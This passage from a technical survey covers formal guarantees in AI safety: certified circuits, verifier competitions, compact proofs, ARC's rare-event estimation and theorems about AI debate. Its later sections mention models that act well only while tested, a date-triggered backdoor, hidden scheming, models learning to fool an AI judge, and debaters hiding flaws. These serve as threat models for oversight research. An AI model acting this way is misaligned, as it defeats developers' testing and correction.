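| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 34 neurons | 19.2% | 12.6, 15.8 | 0.31, 612 |
| GTSRB (road signs) | 48 filters | 27.6% | 28.9, 29.6 | 0.11, 991 |
| TaxiNet (runway images) | 8 filters | 9.5% | 5.8, 6.8 | 0.01, 180 |

The proved circuits were all robust by construction, because the program deleted a component only when the verifier certified the result. The more informative finding is that most ordinary circuits failed, although they were only slightly smaller. On CIFAR-10, a proved circuit had on average fewer than three more filters than an ordinary one and took about 50 minutes to compute.

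The comparison understates how well testing can work. The ordinary method checked each deletion on only three unaltered images. A program that searched for changes to those images that made the circuits fail could probably have rejected many of the bad circuits quickly, though it couldn't have certified the rest.

The certificates are also narrow. They cover changes to each pixel value of up to 0.015 on CIFAR-10 and 0.001 on GTSRB, which are hardly visible. They limit only the difference between the circuit's and the network's scores for the correct label, to 2 on CIFAR-10 and MNIST and 5 on GTSRB. The other labels' scores have no limit, so a certified circuit might still predict a different label from the network.

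Stricter requirements produce larger circuits. When Hadad and colleagues required each of a circuit's ten MNIST scores to stay within 4 of the network's, the proved circuits kept 28 of the 34 neurons on average. When they instead made the neighbourhoods five times wider, the circuits kept about 29. Such circuits are faithful but don't explain much, because they contain most of the network.

Replacement values caused similar problems. Across the four networks, between 33% and 63% of the circuits found with zeros or averages were patching-robust. These percentages exclude checks in which the verifier timed out, as it did in 31% of those on CIFAR-10. The proved circuits were again about the same size as the ordinary ones, and smaller on MNIST. But on CIFAR-10, with a much tighter tolerance of 0.1, every method kept about 65 of the 72 filters.

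### Four kinds of minimality

People want circuits to be small because small circuits are easier to understand. Hadad and colleagues distinguish four meanings of "minimal", and illustrate them with a network that takes two bits, $x_1$ and $x_2$. It has six components:

$$v_1=x_2,\quad v_2=v_3=x_1,\quad v_4=v_5=x_1\oplus x_2,\quad v_6=x_2\oplus x_2 .$$

The symbol $\oplus$ means "exclusive or", which gives 1 if exactly one of two bits is 1, so a bit combined with itself gives 0. The network combines all six components with $\oplus$. The repeated terms cancel, so the output is $x_2$. A circuit is faithful here if it gives $x_2$ for every input.

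| Kind of minimal circuit | Requirement | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Quasi-minimal | Removing at least one of its components breaks it | $\{v_1,v_6\}$ |
| Locally minimal | Removing any single component breaks it | $\{v_1,v_2,v_3\}$ |
| Subset-minimal | Removing any group of components breaks it | $\{v_2,v_4\}$ |
| Cardinally minimal | No faithful circuit has fewer components | $\{v_1\}$ |

The circuit $\{v_1,v_6\}$ needs $v_1$, but $v_6$ is always zero and does nothing. In $\{v_1,v_2,v_3\}$, removing $v_2$ alone leaves a stray $x_1$, and so does removing $v_3$ alone, but removing both leaves $v_1$, which is all we need. The circuit $\{v_2,v_4\}$ works because $x_1\oplus x_1\oplus x_2=x_2$, and neither component works alone, yet it is still twice the size of $\{v_1\}$. (Hadad and colleagues' own example of a quasi-minimal circuit is $\{v_1,\dots,v_5\}$. Removing any one of those five breaks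 it, so it is locally minimal as well.)

Stronger kinds of minimality take more tests. Finding a quasi-minimal circuit in a network of 72 filters takes about seven tests of faithfulness. A single pass through the filters takes 72. A program that repeats passes until it reaches a locally minimal circuit may need 2,628 tests, which is very slow if each test is a proof that takes most of a minute.

A single pass can give a subset-minimal circuit if the test of faithfulness is monotonic, meaning that adding components to a faithful circuit never breaks it. Suppose the final circuit contained a smaller faithful one, and let $c$ be a component in the final circuit but not in the smaller one. When the program tried deleting $c$, the remaining components included the whole smaller circuit. By monotonicity they would have passed the test, and the program would have deleted $c$. The test in the six-component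 example isn't monotonic, because $\{v_1\}$ is faithful and $\{v_1,v_2\}$ isn't, which is why a deletion program can get stuck at $\{v_1,v_2,v_3\}$.

Hadad and colleagues prove that a test is monotonic if it meets three conditions. It must require input-robustness and patching-robustness together, the patching region must contain the input region, and combining some components' activations on one image with other components' activations on another must always give activations that a single image in the region could produce. The third condition is hard to meet in a network with several layers. The first layer's activations determine the second's, so combining the first layer from one image with the second layer from another will usually give activations that no image could produce. When the condition fails, the theorem does not guarantee that the circuit is subset-minimal.

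Finding the smallest possible circuit is harder still. With a monotonic test, one approach is to look for blocking sets, groups of components whose removal breaks the full network. Every faithful circuit must contain at least one member of each blocking set. If the blocking sets are $\{a\}$ and $\{b,c\}$, for example, the smallest faithful circuits are $\{a,b\}$ and $\{a,c\}$. Even an incomplete list of blocking sets gives a lower limit on the size of any faithful circuit.

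On the MNIST network, Hadad and colleagues searched for blocking sets of up to three neurons. There are 6,579 groups of up to three among 34 neurons, but about 167 million among 1,000. The lower limits on circuit size were useful on the small network, where some circuits from a single pass matched them exactly and so could not have been smaller.

### How large a network verifiers can handle

*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes the latest round of an annual contest between verifiers. α,β-CROWN, which Hadad and colleagues also used, won. The largest network in the contest was VGG-16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters. Some of the 18 problems on it let a single pixel vary, and others the whole image. Its inclusion does not show that verification works reliably at that size, because the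 organisers include problems they consider worth attempting, and a tool that runs out of time on a problem scores nothing for it.

The number of parameters is also a poor guide to difficulty. Several of the other large networks have up to 68 million parameters but only two to five inputs, so the region to search has few dimensions.

Transformers, the type of network used in language models, are particularly difficult to verify. The contest's benchmark for vision transformers uses two networks with 68,000 to 76,000 parameters, about 1/1,800 the size of VGG-16. Its designers deliberately used few layers and attention heads, and replaced one standard transformer component. The networks label only about 60% of ordinary test images correctly, and the problems let each pixel change by only one brightness level out of 255.

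Certifying a circuit takes many of these proofs. Hadad and colleagues' program spent about 41 seconds on each CIFAR-10 filter. At that rate, checking the 3,840 channels that *Certified Circuits* considers in ResNet-101, a standard image classifier, would take nearly two days per circuit. Each proof would also be much harder on the larger network. One verifier, NNV, can switch to a statistical method that works better on large networks but gives only a probabilistic guarantee.

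Verifiers can also be wrong. The contest awards 10 points for a correct answer and deducts 150 for an incorrect one. Anyone can check a counterexample by running the network on it, but the organisers generally don't know the right answer in advance, so a mistaken claim of proof may go unnoticed unless another tool finds a counterexample. Ladner and colleagues point out that many verification algorithms assume exact arithmetic, while computers round their results. A property that holds in exact arithmetic might fail on a real machine if the result is close to the tolerance.

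An AI model wrote most of vibecheck, the tool that came second. Its developers built it in two months with Anthropic's Claude Code. This suggests that good verifiers are becoming easier to write, though verification itself is as hard as before.

### Voting on components

*Certified Circuits* uses randomized smoothing instead of a verifier, so it works on much larger networks. It addresses a different weakness of ordinary circuits, which can change markedly when someone merely rewords the prompts used to find them. The method starts with a dataset representing a concept, such as 50 photographs of crocodiles. It deletes each example with probability $p$, runs an ordinary discovery algorithm on the remaining examples, and repeats this many times with fresh deletions.

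Each run counts as a vote on every component. If a component's probability of inclusion is above a threshold $t$, it goes into the circuit, and if its probability of exclusion is above $t$, it stays out. When the votes are more evenly split, the method abstains, and the circuit omits that component too. The guarantee covers up to

$$r=\left\lfloor\frac{\log(1.5-t)}{\log p}\right\rfloor$$

edits, where one edit adds, removes or replaces one example.

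The formula comes from comparing the original dataset with one that differs from it by $r$ edits. In any run, the random deletions remove all the affected examples with probability $p^r$, in which case both datasets produce the same circuit. A component's share of the votes can therefore differ between the datasets by at most $1-p^r$. A share that started above $t$ stays above one half if $t-(1-p^r)\ge\tfrac12$, and solving this for $r$ gives the formula.

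For example, if $t=0.95$ and $p=0.9$, then $\log0.55/\log0.9$ is about 5.7, so the guarantee covers five edits. Each run keeps only about a tenth of the data, or five of the 50 photographs. A larger $p$ would cover more edits but leave the discovery algorithm with even less data.

The theorem is worded as if the method's decision stays the same after the edits, but the proof shows only that the majority doesn't switch sides. In the example, five edits could reduce a component's share from 0.95 to about 0.54. Most runs would still include it, but the method would now abstain on it, so the certified circuit could shrink.

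Nobody can calculate the exact probabilities, so the method estimates them from 1,000 runs, allowing for sampling error and for testing thousands of components at once. The guarantee then holds with 99.9% confidence. The runs take little compute when the discovery algorithm scores each image separately, because the program can save and reuse the scores. On ResNet-101, finding a certified circuit took 2.4 seconds, compared with 1.0 for an ordinary one.

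### Results on larger networks

*Certified Circuits* tested the method on 100 classes of ImageNet photographs, using 50 photographs to find each circuit. On ResNet-101, the certified circuits recognised their own class in 95% of the photographs, compared with 83% for ordinary circuits and 78% for the full network. The certified circuits used 34% of the channels, and the ordinary circuits used 70%. The advantage in accuracy was greatest on ImageNet-A, a set of photographs chosen because classifiers get them wrong, where the certified circuits scored 94% and the ordinary ones 60%.

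These scores do not measure faithfulness. The test for the crocodile circuit contains only crocodiles, so a circuit that answered "crocodile" to everything would score 100%. The full network recognises 7% of the ImageNet-A photographs, so a circuit that gets 94% of them right must disagree with the network on at least 87% and describes its behaviour on those images badly. The team measured the 95% score on ordinary photographs with the same images it used to find the circuits.

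The pictures that activate each component give better evidence that voting helps. In the circuit for digital watches, the components that won the vote responded to watch faces and dials. Those on which the method abstained often responded to human hands and wrists, which appear in many watch photographs but aren't part of the watch. On a vision transformer, however, certified circuits were at most about two percentage points more accurate than ordinary ones.

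The team also tested GPT-2 Small, an early language model, on three simple tasks, one of which was working out which of two people received an object. The certified circuits used 38 to 75% fewer connections than the ordinary ones. Both kinds of circuit and the full model answered all 100 test prompts for each task correctly, so the circuits always agreed with the model. If those prompts are a random sample, the true rate of disagreement could still be as high as 3%. On prompts with added distractions, the certified circuits did as well or slightly better. In the hardest case, they scored 91%, compared with 85% for ordinary circuits and 79% for the full model.

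For images, the guarantee with $p=0.6$ and $t=0.95$ covers a single edit to a set of 50 photographs. For GPT-2, the guarantees cover between 8 and 59 edits to a set of 100 prompts, but most of those settings use $p=0.99$, which leaves one prompt per run on average and would leave none in about 37% of runs. A component can then get 85% of the votes only if many of the empty runs count as votes for it, so the result depends partly on how the program handles an empty dataset. A larger dataset avoids this problem. With 1,000 photographs per class, certified circuits for ResNet-101 still outperformed ordinary ones at 59 edits.

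### What the certificates leave open

Neither kind of certificate implies the other. A component can win every vote even if its circuit fails on a slightly altered image. And a circuit proved to match the network on three photographs and slightly altered versions of them may differ from the circuit found using three other photographs.

The voting method accepts any discovery algorithm, so someone could use it with Hadad and colleagues' program. But 1,000 runs of 50 minutes each would take more than a month for one CIFAR-10 circuit, and the verifier would still have to check the circuit that won the vote.

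Neither certificate shows that the circuit is the network's true mechanism. A network can contain several faithful circuits, and an algorithm that always tries deletions in the same order may return the same one every time. That circuit would win the vote unanimously only because of the order. Voting also doesn't correct a flaw that runs through the whole dataset. If every photograph of a crocodile also shows water, components that respond to water will keep winning votes however many photographs the method deletes.

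Each certificate covers only one model, so a laboratory that found a circuit for deceptive answers in a small language model would have to search again in a larger one. The voting method could probably run on the larger model, but its guarantee would cover only a few edits to the prompts, and a new kind of conversation would change all of them. A verifier would have to handle a transformer far larger than those in the contest's benchmark. The laboratory would also have to decide which inputs count as close to a given prompt, because it can't change a word by 1% as it could a pixel.

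## Bounding a model's behaviour from its internals

A certified circuit matches its network near a few chosen inputs, but a developer can't use it to determine how often the whole network gives right or dangerous answers. Developers can learn little about very rare events from sampling, and checking every possible input is feasible only for tiny networks. Some researchers use what they know about a network's internals to shorten proofs about its behaviour, and others use it to improve estimates of that behaviour.

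### Compact proofs

In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) studied small transformers that read a list of whole numbers and output the largest. In the main experiment, each list has four numbers between 0 and 63, so there are $64^4=16{,}777{,}216$ possible lists. They trained 151 models from different random starting points, which were right on 99.92% of lists on average. Each model has a single attention head and about 8,300 weights.

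The proofs have two parts. A mathematical argument shows that a certain calculation on the weights never gives a figure above the model's true accuracy, whatever the weights are. A computer then runs the calculation on one model's weights. The argument is short, so the amount of arithmetic is a good measure of the proof's length. Checking the model on every list also counts as a proof, but it takes about 141 trillion operations.

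An attention head gives each number in the list a weight and uses the weights to combine information from the numbers. In these models, raising a number by one multiplies its weight by about 3.4. The largest number therefore gets most of the weight, and the head copies it to the output.

The structure of the head makes a much shorter proof possible. Take the list (12, 40, 57, 9), and leave out the small effects of position. The model prefers 57 to a particular wrong answer if

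$$g(12)+g(40)+g(57)+g(9)>0,$$

where $g(t)$ is the attention weight on $t$ multiplied by how far $t$ favours 57 over the wrong answer, given that the list ends in 9. Now suppose the model also prefers 57 on the simpler lists (12, 12, 57, 9) and (40, 40, 57, 9). Then

$$2g(12)+g(57)+g(9)>0\quad\text{and}\quad 2g(40)+g(57)+g(9)>0,$$

and the average of these two sums is the sum for the original list. The computer therefore needs to check only lists with at most three different numbers, which are the largest, the last and one other. There are fewer than 90,000 ways to choose them. To allow for position, the calculation assumes the worst order.

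Even shorter proofs use simpler approximations of the model's parts, so they don't have to go through combinations of three numbers. They assume the worst about whatever the approximations leave out.

| Proof | Operations | Average guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Check every list | 141 trillion | 99.92% |
| Check lists with at most three different numbers | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Avoid combinations of three numbers | 2 million | 70.2% |
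| The same, but take worst cases separately | 2 million | 34.9% |

The last two rows differ because of an error that also makes a verifier's simplest bounds too loose. When two parts of a calculation depend on the same number, taking the worst case for each part separately may assume two different values for that number. Gross and colleagues reduced this error by moving the second part's average for each value into the first part before taking the worst cases.

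Another source of looseness is harder to remove. The model's attention weights depend on a product of four matrices. Approximating the whole product worked well, but when Gross and colleagues approximated the matrices separately and assumed the errors combined in the worst way, their bound on the total error was orders of magnitude larger than the real error, and the guarantee became trivial. A hundred independent errors of plus or minus 1 usually add up to about 10, but a proof has to allow for 100 unless someone can rule it out. Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short explanation of why errors in a network don't build up, which would make useful guarantees hard to prove for networks with many layers.

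Compact proofs also provide a way to grade explanations. Among proofs of similar length, the guaranteed accuracy was higher for models whose attention more closely matched the simple description. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends the method because it rewards both accuracy and simplicity. A wrong explanation can only lower the guaranteed accuracy, so it can't get a misleadingly high score, as a feature description for a random network can.

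The method is still far from applying to language models. Gross and colleagues' networks have one layer and lack several standard components, and their task has an exact right answer. Even with one layer, a vocabulary of 48,262 tokens, which is common for small language models, would have nearly 40 trillion combinations of three tokens. The shorter proofs would need only a few billion pairs, but they lose much of the accuracy.

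### Presuming independence

Gross and colleagues suggest that future work might replace worst-case guarantees with reasoning about typical cases. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that works on alignment theory, has pursued this idea since 2022 through what it calls heuristic arguments. A heuristic argument starts from the assumption that quantities are independent, then adds a correction for each dependence discovered.

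For example, suppose an input has three independent features $a$, $b$ and $c$, each equal to 1 with probability 1/10 and otherwise 0. One unit of a network computes $ab$, another computes $ac$, and the network does something dangerous when both are 1. Each unit is 1 with probability 1/100, so if they were independent, the danger would have a probability of 1 in 10,000. However, anyone who looks inside the network can see that both units use $a$. For any two quantities,

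$$\mathbb E[XY]=\mathbb E[X]\,\mathbb E[Y]+\mathrm{Cov}(X,Y),$$

and here

$$\mathrm{Cov}(ab,ac)=\mathrm{Var}(a)\,\mathbb E[b]\,\mathbb E[c]=0.09\times0.01=0.0009 .$$

The corrected estimate is $0.0001+0.0009=0.001$, or 1 in 1,000. This is exactly the probability that all three features are 1, so the first estimate was a tenth of the true value.

A proof that didn't use the shared feature would have to allow for any possible dependence between the units. Two units that are each on 1% of the time might always be on together, so the proved limit would be 1 in 100. This limit is ten times too high, but the true rate cannot exceed it. The heuristic estimate has no such guarantee. Someone who overlooked the shared feature would have reported 1 in 10,000, with no sign in the calculation that this was too low.

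When quantities are independent, estimating them separately can take far fewer samples. In an example from ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025), a catastrophe happens only if three independent conditions hold, each with a probability of one in a million. We can estimate the three probabilities from about three million samples and multiply them to get $10^{-18}$. Estimating the catastrophe's probability directly would take about $10^{18}$ samples.

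ARC also has a strict rule against assuming that untested behaviour resembles tested behaviour. Suppose a heuristic argument puts a network's average output at 0, and the network then outputs 1 on 100 test inputs. Ordinary sampling would estimate the average as 1. Under ARC's rule, the estimate is 100 divided by the number of possible inputs, which is still almost 0, until someone finds a structural reason for the 1s. ARC uses this rule because it is worried about models that behave well only while people are testing them, though the rule seems perverse for an ordinary program. Hilton (2025), in *Low probability estimation*, gives the example of a model that behaves normally until it detects that the year is 2032. Earlier tests might never trigger the bad behaviour, but the network must contain something that recognises the date.

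### Estimating rare outputs

Forecasts from samples, like those of Jones and colleagues, extrapolate from the worst prompts in a test. In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) asked whether a model's gradients and activations could help estimate the probability of much rarer events. They estimated how often transformers with one, two and four layers would rank a particular token first when given eight kinds of random text, such as hexadecimal strings and English words in no meaningful order.

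To find the true probability of each output token, the researchers ran each model on about 4.3 billion texts of each kind. They then selected 256 tokens with probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000. Each estimation method was limited to the equivalent of 65,536 runs, so few that ordinary sampling would usually not produce the selected token even once.

Two of their four methods use importance sampling, which draws texts from a distribution $q$ that makes the event more common and then corrects for the change. If $p$ is the original distribution, then

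$$P(\text{event})=\mathbb E_{x\sim q}\!\left[\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}\,\mathbf 1[\text{event on }x]\right].$$

For example, if the event occurs in one in 1,000 texts from $q$, and each of those texts is a million times more likely under $q$ than under $p$, the event's probability under $p$ is one in a billion. Both methods use gradients to choose tokens that make the event more likely. One changes the probability of each token separately, and the other can also find combinations of tokens that work together.

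The other two methods extrapolate from the model's activations or scores. Quadratic logit decomposition splits the final activations from each text into two uncorrelated parts, then pairs every first part with every second part. This turns 65,536 real samples into about 4.3 billion artificial ones. But it assumes the two parts are independent, and uncorrelated parts can still depend on each other. The simplest method fits a bell curve to the gap between the chosen token's score and the highest score.

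The two importance sampling methods performed best, followed by quadratic logit decomposition. The bell curve was barely better than always guessing the best constant. Wu and Hilton remain interested in extrapolation because importance sampling has to find inputs that cause the event, which can be impossible. For example, if a model computes a cryptographic hash, nobody can feasibly find an input that gives a chosen output, but it's easy to estimate that output's probability by treating the hash as random.

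The ranking also depended on how they scored the estimates. For a true probability $p$ and an estimate $\hat p$, their penalty was

$$\frac{p}{\hat p}-\ln\frac{p}{\hat p}-1 .$$

The penalty is 6.7 for an estimate ten times too low, 1.4 for one ten times too high, and infinite for an estimate of zero. Many of the raw estimates were zero, so Wu and Hilton first adjusted each method's results with a curve fitted to the true probabilities, which nobody would know in practice.

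In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) removed the adjustment and used penalties that stay finite when an estimate is zero. They found that importance sampling often gave estimates of zero for the rarest tokens, while quadratic logit decomposition tended to overestimate their probabilities. They also introduced a method that approaches a rare event in stages. For example, if each of six stages has a 10% chance of happening given that the previous one happened, the event has a probability of one in a million.

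When high and low estimates were penalised about equally, the staged method did best on the one-layer and four-layer models and tied with quadratic logit decomposition on the two-layer model. Quadratic logit decomposition did better when underestimates were penalised much more heavily, which is often the right way to score a safety test because a developer who gets an estimate of zero may stop looking. The staged method made some large underestimates, especially on hexadecimal strings, because it samples from a fitted distribution that can miss unusual activations. Even the true values are uncertain for the rarest tokens, since a one-in-a-billion event occurs only about four times in 4.3 billion runs.

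### Competing with random sampling

In 2025 ARC adopted a more concrete goal, based on a conjecture it calls the matching sampling principle. Under this conjecture, every network has a fairly short explanation of its structure, and a program can use this explanation to estimate the network's average output at least as accurately as random sampling does in about the same computing time. The program must follow ARC's rule about untested behaviour. The explanation can't simply contain the answer, because the program has to do well on a question chosen at random from many. ARC expects that such explanations could be as long as the network's list of weights and make no sense to a person.

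Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, estimate the average output of an untrained multilayer perceptron (MLP) without running it. An MLP is a network in which every unit in one layer feeds every unit in the next. Their method starts with normally distributed inputs and calculates the approximate means and covariances of each layer's activations from those of the layer before. It can also track higher-order cumulants, which measure dependences among three or more quantities.

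The covariances matter even for an average. Suppose a unit computes $\max(0,X+Y)$, where $X$ and $Y$ each have mean 0 and variance 1 and their sum is normally distributed. Its average output is

$$\sqrt{\frac{2+2\,\mathrm{Cov}(X,Y)}{2\pi}},$$

which is 0.56 if $X$ and $Y$ are independent and 0.69 if their covariance is 0.5. If the method missed this covariance, it would pass a wrong average to the next layer.

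Wu and colleagues proved that, for a fixed number of layers of width $n$, their best method reaches a typical error of $\varepsilon$ in time proportional to $n/\varepsilon^2$, compared with $n^2/\varepsilon^2$ for random sampling. The proof requires polynomial activation functions and a small enough $\varepsilon$. In experiments with layers of 256 units, the best versions beat sampling by a factor of about 1,000 with two hidden layers and 10 to 100 with four. The most detailed version did worse than sampling with eight hidden layers.

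The results for rare events are more relevant to safety. Using about as much computation as 5,695 samples, one version of the method estimated probabilities of around 1 in 570,000 with an error below 30%. Ordinary sampling with the same amount of computation would do worse than always guessing zero. These comparisons count arithmetic operations, and ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* (2026) notes that the unoptimised programs often take longer to run than sampling.

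The theorem guarantees the method's accuracy on average over networks with random weights, but it doesn't limit the error on any particular network. A trained network also isn't a random draw. Training can make a few high-order dependences important, and the method leaves these out. ARC compares random networks to the base case of a proof by induction. The inductive step, which is still missing, would be a way to update the explanation each time training changes the weights.

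ARC wants to build the explanation during training because a finished network might be impossible to analyse. Most cryptographers believe that someone can scramble a program so thoroughly that no efficient analysis reveals more than the program's inputs and outputs. An ARC researcher wrote in 2026 that ARC didn't yet fully understand any non-trivial example of finding structure and using it in an estimate, and that continued failure on simple examples would be a "huge red flag".

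*Obstacles in ARC's agenda* raises the related problem that an explanation of limited length can't cover everything a network does. The explanation would have to cover scheming, in which a model hides its real aims, even if the scheming didn't affect performance in training. But it couldn't cover all the other things that don't affect performance. In a later reply, someone who had returned to ARC says that the answers to most such questions were much clearer in 2026, though there is still no demonstration on a trained language model.

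ARC also runs a public contest on the problem with AIcrowd, a machine learning competition platform, offering at least $100,000 in prizes. According to AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live*, the second phase uses networks with 16 layers of 1,024 units and closes on 17 October 2026. The networks are still random, and AIcrowd calls methods for trained networks the ultimate goal and "remarkably hard".

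### Borrowing from physics

Physicists can predict the pressure of a gas without knowing where each molecule is. Renormalisation is a family of techniques for working out how a physical description changes when we stop tracking small-scale detail, and which details still matter. *Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability* (2026) proposes a similar framework for neural networks. The framework would track how small features combine into larger ones and bound the influence of the fine detail that an explanation discards.

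This could help with the errors that weakened the compact proofs. Suppose an explanation leaves out a part of the activations no larger than 0.01, and ten layers follow. The output could be wrong by about 10 if each layer could double the error, but by at most 0.00001 if we could prove that each layer at least halves it. In the second case, we could safely ignore the omitted part.

The paper is a research agenda that proposes to develop these tools and bounds. It draws on established physics, but that doesn't show that the discarded detail in a language model fades in this way. Physicists can often rely on what happens in nearly all arrangements of molecules, whereas a worst-case guarantee has to cover the rare exceptions too. For example, a model might misbehave only when its input contains one particular date. A method that averaged away this small detail would miss the behaviour, unless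 its bound was large enough to indicate that something important might be missing.

### Estimates for a current language model

None of this work yet gives a usable bound on the behaviour of a current language model, partly because the inputs are hard to describe. Wu and Hilton chose every token independently, and Wu and colleagues used normally distributed numbers, but no known formula describes the distribution of real conversations. ARC would accept learning that distribution from samples, since nobody has optimised real users' questions to fool the tester, but it has spent very little time on the problem.

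The behaviour also needs an exact definition. Wu and Hilton suggest asking a second language model whether the first one's code contains a bug, and counting each "yes" as an instance of the behaviour. A laboratory could define deception in the same way, but the estimate would then include the second model's mistakes. Training the first model to lower the estimate could also teach it to fool the second model.

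Importance sampling is probably the closest to practical use, because it can work on a trained model without a full explanation of its internals. Parulekar and Liu describe a 2026 method by Angell and colleagues that estimates how often a model gives a harmful answer to one fixed prompt. It alters the model's activations to make harmful answers more common, then reweights the results to recover the original probability. This needs far fewer samples than sampling from the unaltered model. For the laboratory with the deception probe, a similar estimate could show which prompts most need testing. But if the altered model never produced a deceptive answer, the estimate would be zero, and the laboratory couldn't tell whether deception was extremely rare or the alteration had failed to bring it out.

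## Theorems about alignment training and oversight

A developer might look for a guarantee about how a model is trained, instead of estimating how often the finished model misbehaves. Training usually rewards answers that a person or another model judges to be good, so it becomes unreliable when the judge can't tell good answers from bad ones. Theorists have proved results about debates between AI systems, about weak models that supervise stronger ones, and about training from human feedback.

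### What a limited judge can decide

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed training two AI systems to debate a question before a human judge, rewarding whichever one the judge prefers. They hoped lying would be harder than refuting a lie. A debate only has to follow one line of disagreement, even though the answer may depend on a huge number of points.

For example, there are 25 prime numbers up to 100. Suppose one debater, Alice, claims there are 26. The judge asks how many there are up to 50, and she correctly says 15. This commits her to 11 between 51 and 100, where there are only 10, so her opponent Bob challenges that half. After at most seven halvings of the range, they disagree about a single number, and the judge checks whether it is prime. The debate would take only about 330 halvings for the primes up to $10^{100}$, which nobody could list.

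To state the general result, Irving and colleagues replaced the judge with a program $H$ that runs in polynomial time. Alice can win a debate about the question $q$ if

$$\exists x_0\,\forall x_1\,\exists x_2\cdots\; H(q,x_0,x_1,x_2,\ldots)=1 ,$$

which means that she has an opening statement $x_0$ such that, whatever Bob replies, she has a further statement, and so on until the judge sides with her. A judge who only checks a proposed answer can settle the problems in the class NP. If the number of statements can grow polynomially with the length of the question, optimal debaters can settle every problem in PSPACE, the class a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. Most computer scientists believe that PSPACE is much larger than NP. *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) adds that the judge needs to look at very little of the debate, an amount that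 grows only with the logarithm of the question's length.

The theorem assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power and play perfectly, and that the judge never makes a mistake about the final statement. Irving and colleagues called the result an analogy and said that only experiments could show whether debate works with people. In their experiment, two programs took turns revealing pixels of a handwritten digit to a judge that saw nothing else. With six random pixels, the judge was right 59.4% of the time. When an honest program and a dishonest one chose the pixels, and the dishonest one had to name its false digit in advance, the judge was right 88.9% of the time. Neither program could lie about a pixel, so the experiment tested whether the judge could cope with misleading selections of evidence but didn't test false statements about that evidence.

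### Flaws that nobody can find

Bob can win the argument about primes only if he knows which half contains the mistake. In 2020 Beth Barnes described debates in which neither side knows, which researchers call the obfuscated arguments problem. Suppose Alice claims that a 600-digit number is prime, when it is the product of two secret primes. Both debaters know from a fast test that the number isn't prime. Alice then divides the possible factors into ten ranges and claims, for each range, that it contains no factor. At least one of these claims is false, but Bob would have to factor the number to find out which, and nobody knows a fast way to do that.

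*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023) proves that, for some questions, the side with the correct answer has the higher expected reward even when both debaters have limited computing power. However, the debaters have to write out the whole argument in steps that a person could judge. For a large piece of software, this would mean documenting how and why every part works.

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025) made Bob's job easier in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*. Alice, the prover, still divides her claim into subclaims, but Bob, the estimator, only estimates the probability of each. Alice then picks a subclaim and says whether Bob's probability is too high or too low. They repeat the process on that subclaim, and human judgement settles the last round. Alice's reward is proportional to Bob's error, provided she gets its direction right.

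In the example, Bob can give each of the ten claims a 10% chance of being false. If Alice can't find the false one either, she will probably pick a true one, for which Bob's probability is off by only 0.1. If she hides the flaw again in the next round, his error will be about 0.01, so she gains very little from a flaw she can't find herself.

Honest arguments can also suffer, because Bob can express a little doubt about many subclaims at once. If an argument has 100 steps that must all be right, a 1% doubt about each step could add up to complete doubt about the conclusion. The theorem therefore requires honest arguments to be stable. If each subclaim's answer changes with probability at most $\epsilon$, then

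$$P(\text{the conclusion changes})\le\rho\,\epsilon ,$$

where $\rho$ measures how sensitive the argument is. Suppose two thirds of the studies of a drug say that it works, and Alice's conclusion is that a majority do. Overturning it would take errors in a quarter of the favourable studies. If each has at most a probability $\epsilon$ of being wrong, this happens with probability at most $4\epsilon$, so $\rho=4$. For the 100-step argument, $\rho=100$.

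The stability condition rules out many mathematical proofs, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest checking in Lean instead. If the only arguments Alice can find are unstable, she will tend to lose even when she is right. This makes the method less useful, but the guarantee against false arguments doesn't depend on stability.

It is much harder to check that the conditions hold often enough. If the debate has depth $d$, the theorem guarantees that Alice answers more than $1-5\varepsilon$ of questions correctly once training reaches equilibrium. But stability may fail on at most a fraction $\varepsilon/\rho^{d+1}$ of questions, and so may Alice's ability to answer all the subclaims. With $\rho=4$, $d=5$ and $\varepsilon=0.01$, the theorem guarantees 95% accuracy if each condition fails on no more than about one question in 410,000. By the zero-failure formula, establishing this by sampling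 would take more than a million questions without a failure. (The condition is sufficient, so training might still work if it fails more often.)

The theorem also doesn't show how to train Bob. The proof constructs his strategy with an algorithm that needs the true answers, so nobody can run it on the problems that matter. It establishes only that a good strategy of limited size exists, and the size limit includes a factor of $2^{3q}$ for $q$ subclaims, or about a billion for ten subclaims. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) argues that research on overseeing stronger AI systems should put learning at its centre, which seems right given this gap.

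An earlier version of the main theorem was wrong because it defined stability using the wrong probabilities. Three of the paper's authors found and fixed the error. As with the first proofs for Adam and AMSGrad, publication did not make the theorem a reliable guarantee.

### Checking sensitivity during the debate

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) gives a simpler protocol for the same class of problems. Alice must state an answer to every subclaim. Bob can then either show that her conclusion is too sensitive to those answers, in which case she loses, or continue the debate on a randomly chosen subclaim.

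Suppose Alice claims that most of 99 papers support a theory, and counts 66 that do. If she is wrong about the majority, at most 49 really do, so at least 17 of her 66 answers are false. If Bob checks one of the 66 at random, he has at least a 26% chance, approximately, of finding a false one. If she had counted only 50, a single false answer could change the result, and Bob would have only a 2% chance of picking it. He could instead object that her argument is too sensitive to a single error.

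A false claim therefore leads to another false claim with probability at least $1/\rho$ at each level, so Alice loses with probability at least $\rho^{-d}$. If $\rho=4$ and $d=5$, she loses at least one debate in 1,024 on average. About 3,000 debates would give a 95% chance of catching her at least once. If each claim in the tree is divided into 99, checking every final claim would take 9.5 billion judgements.

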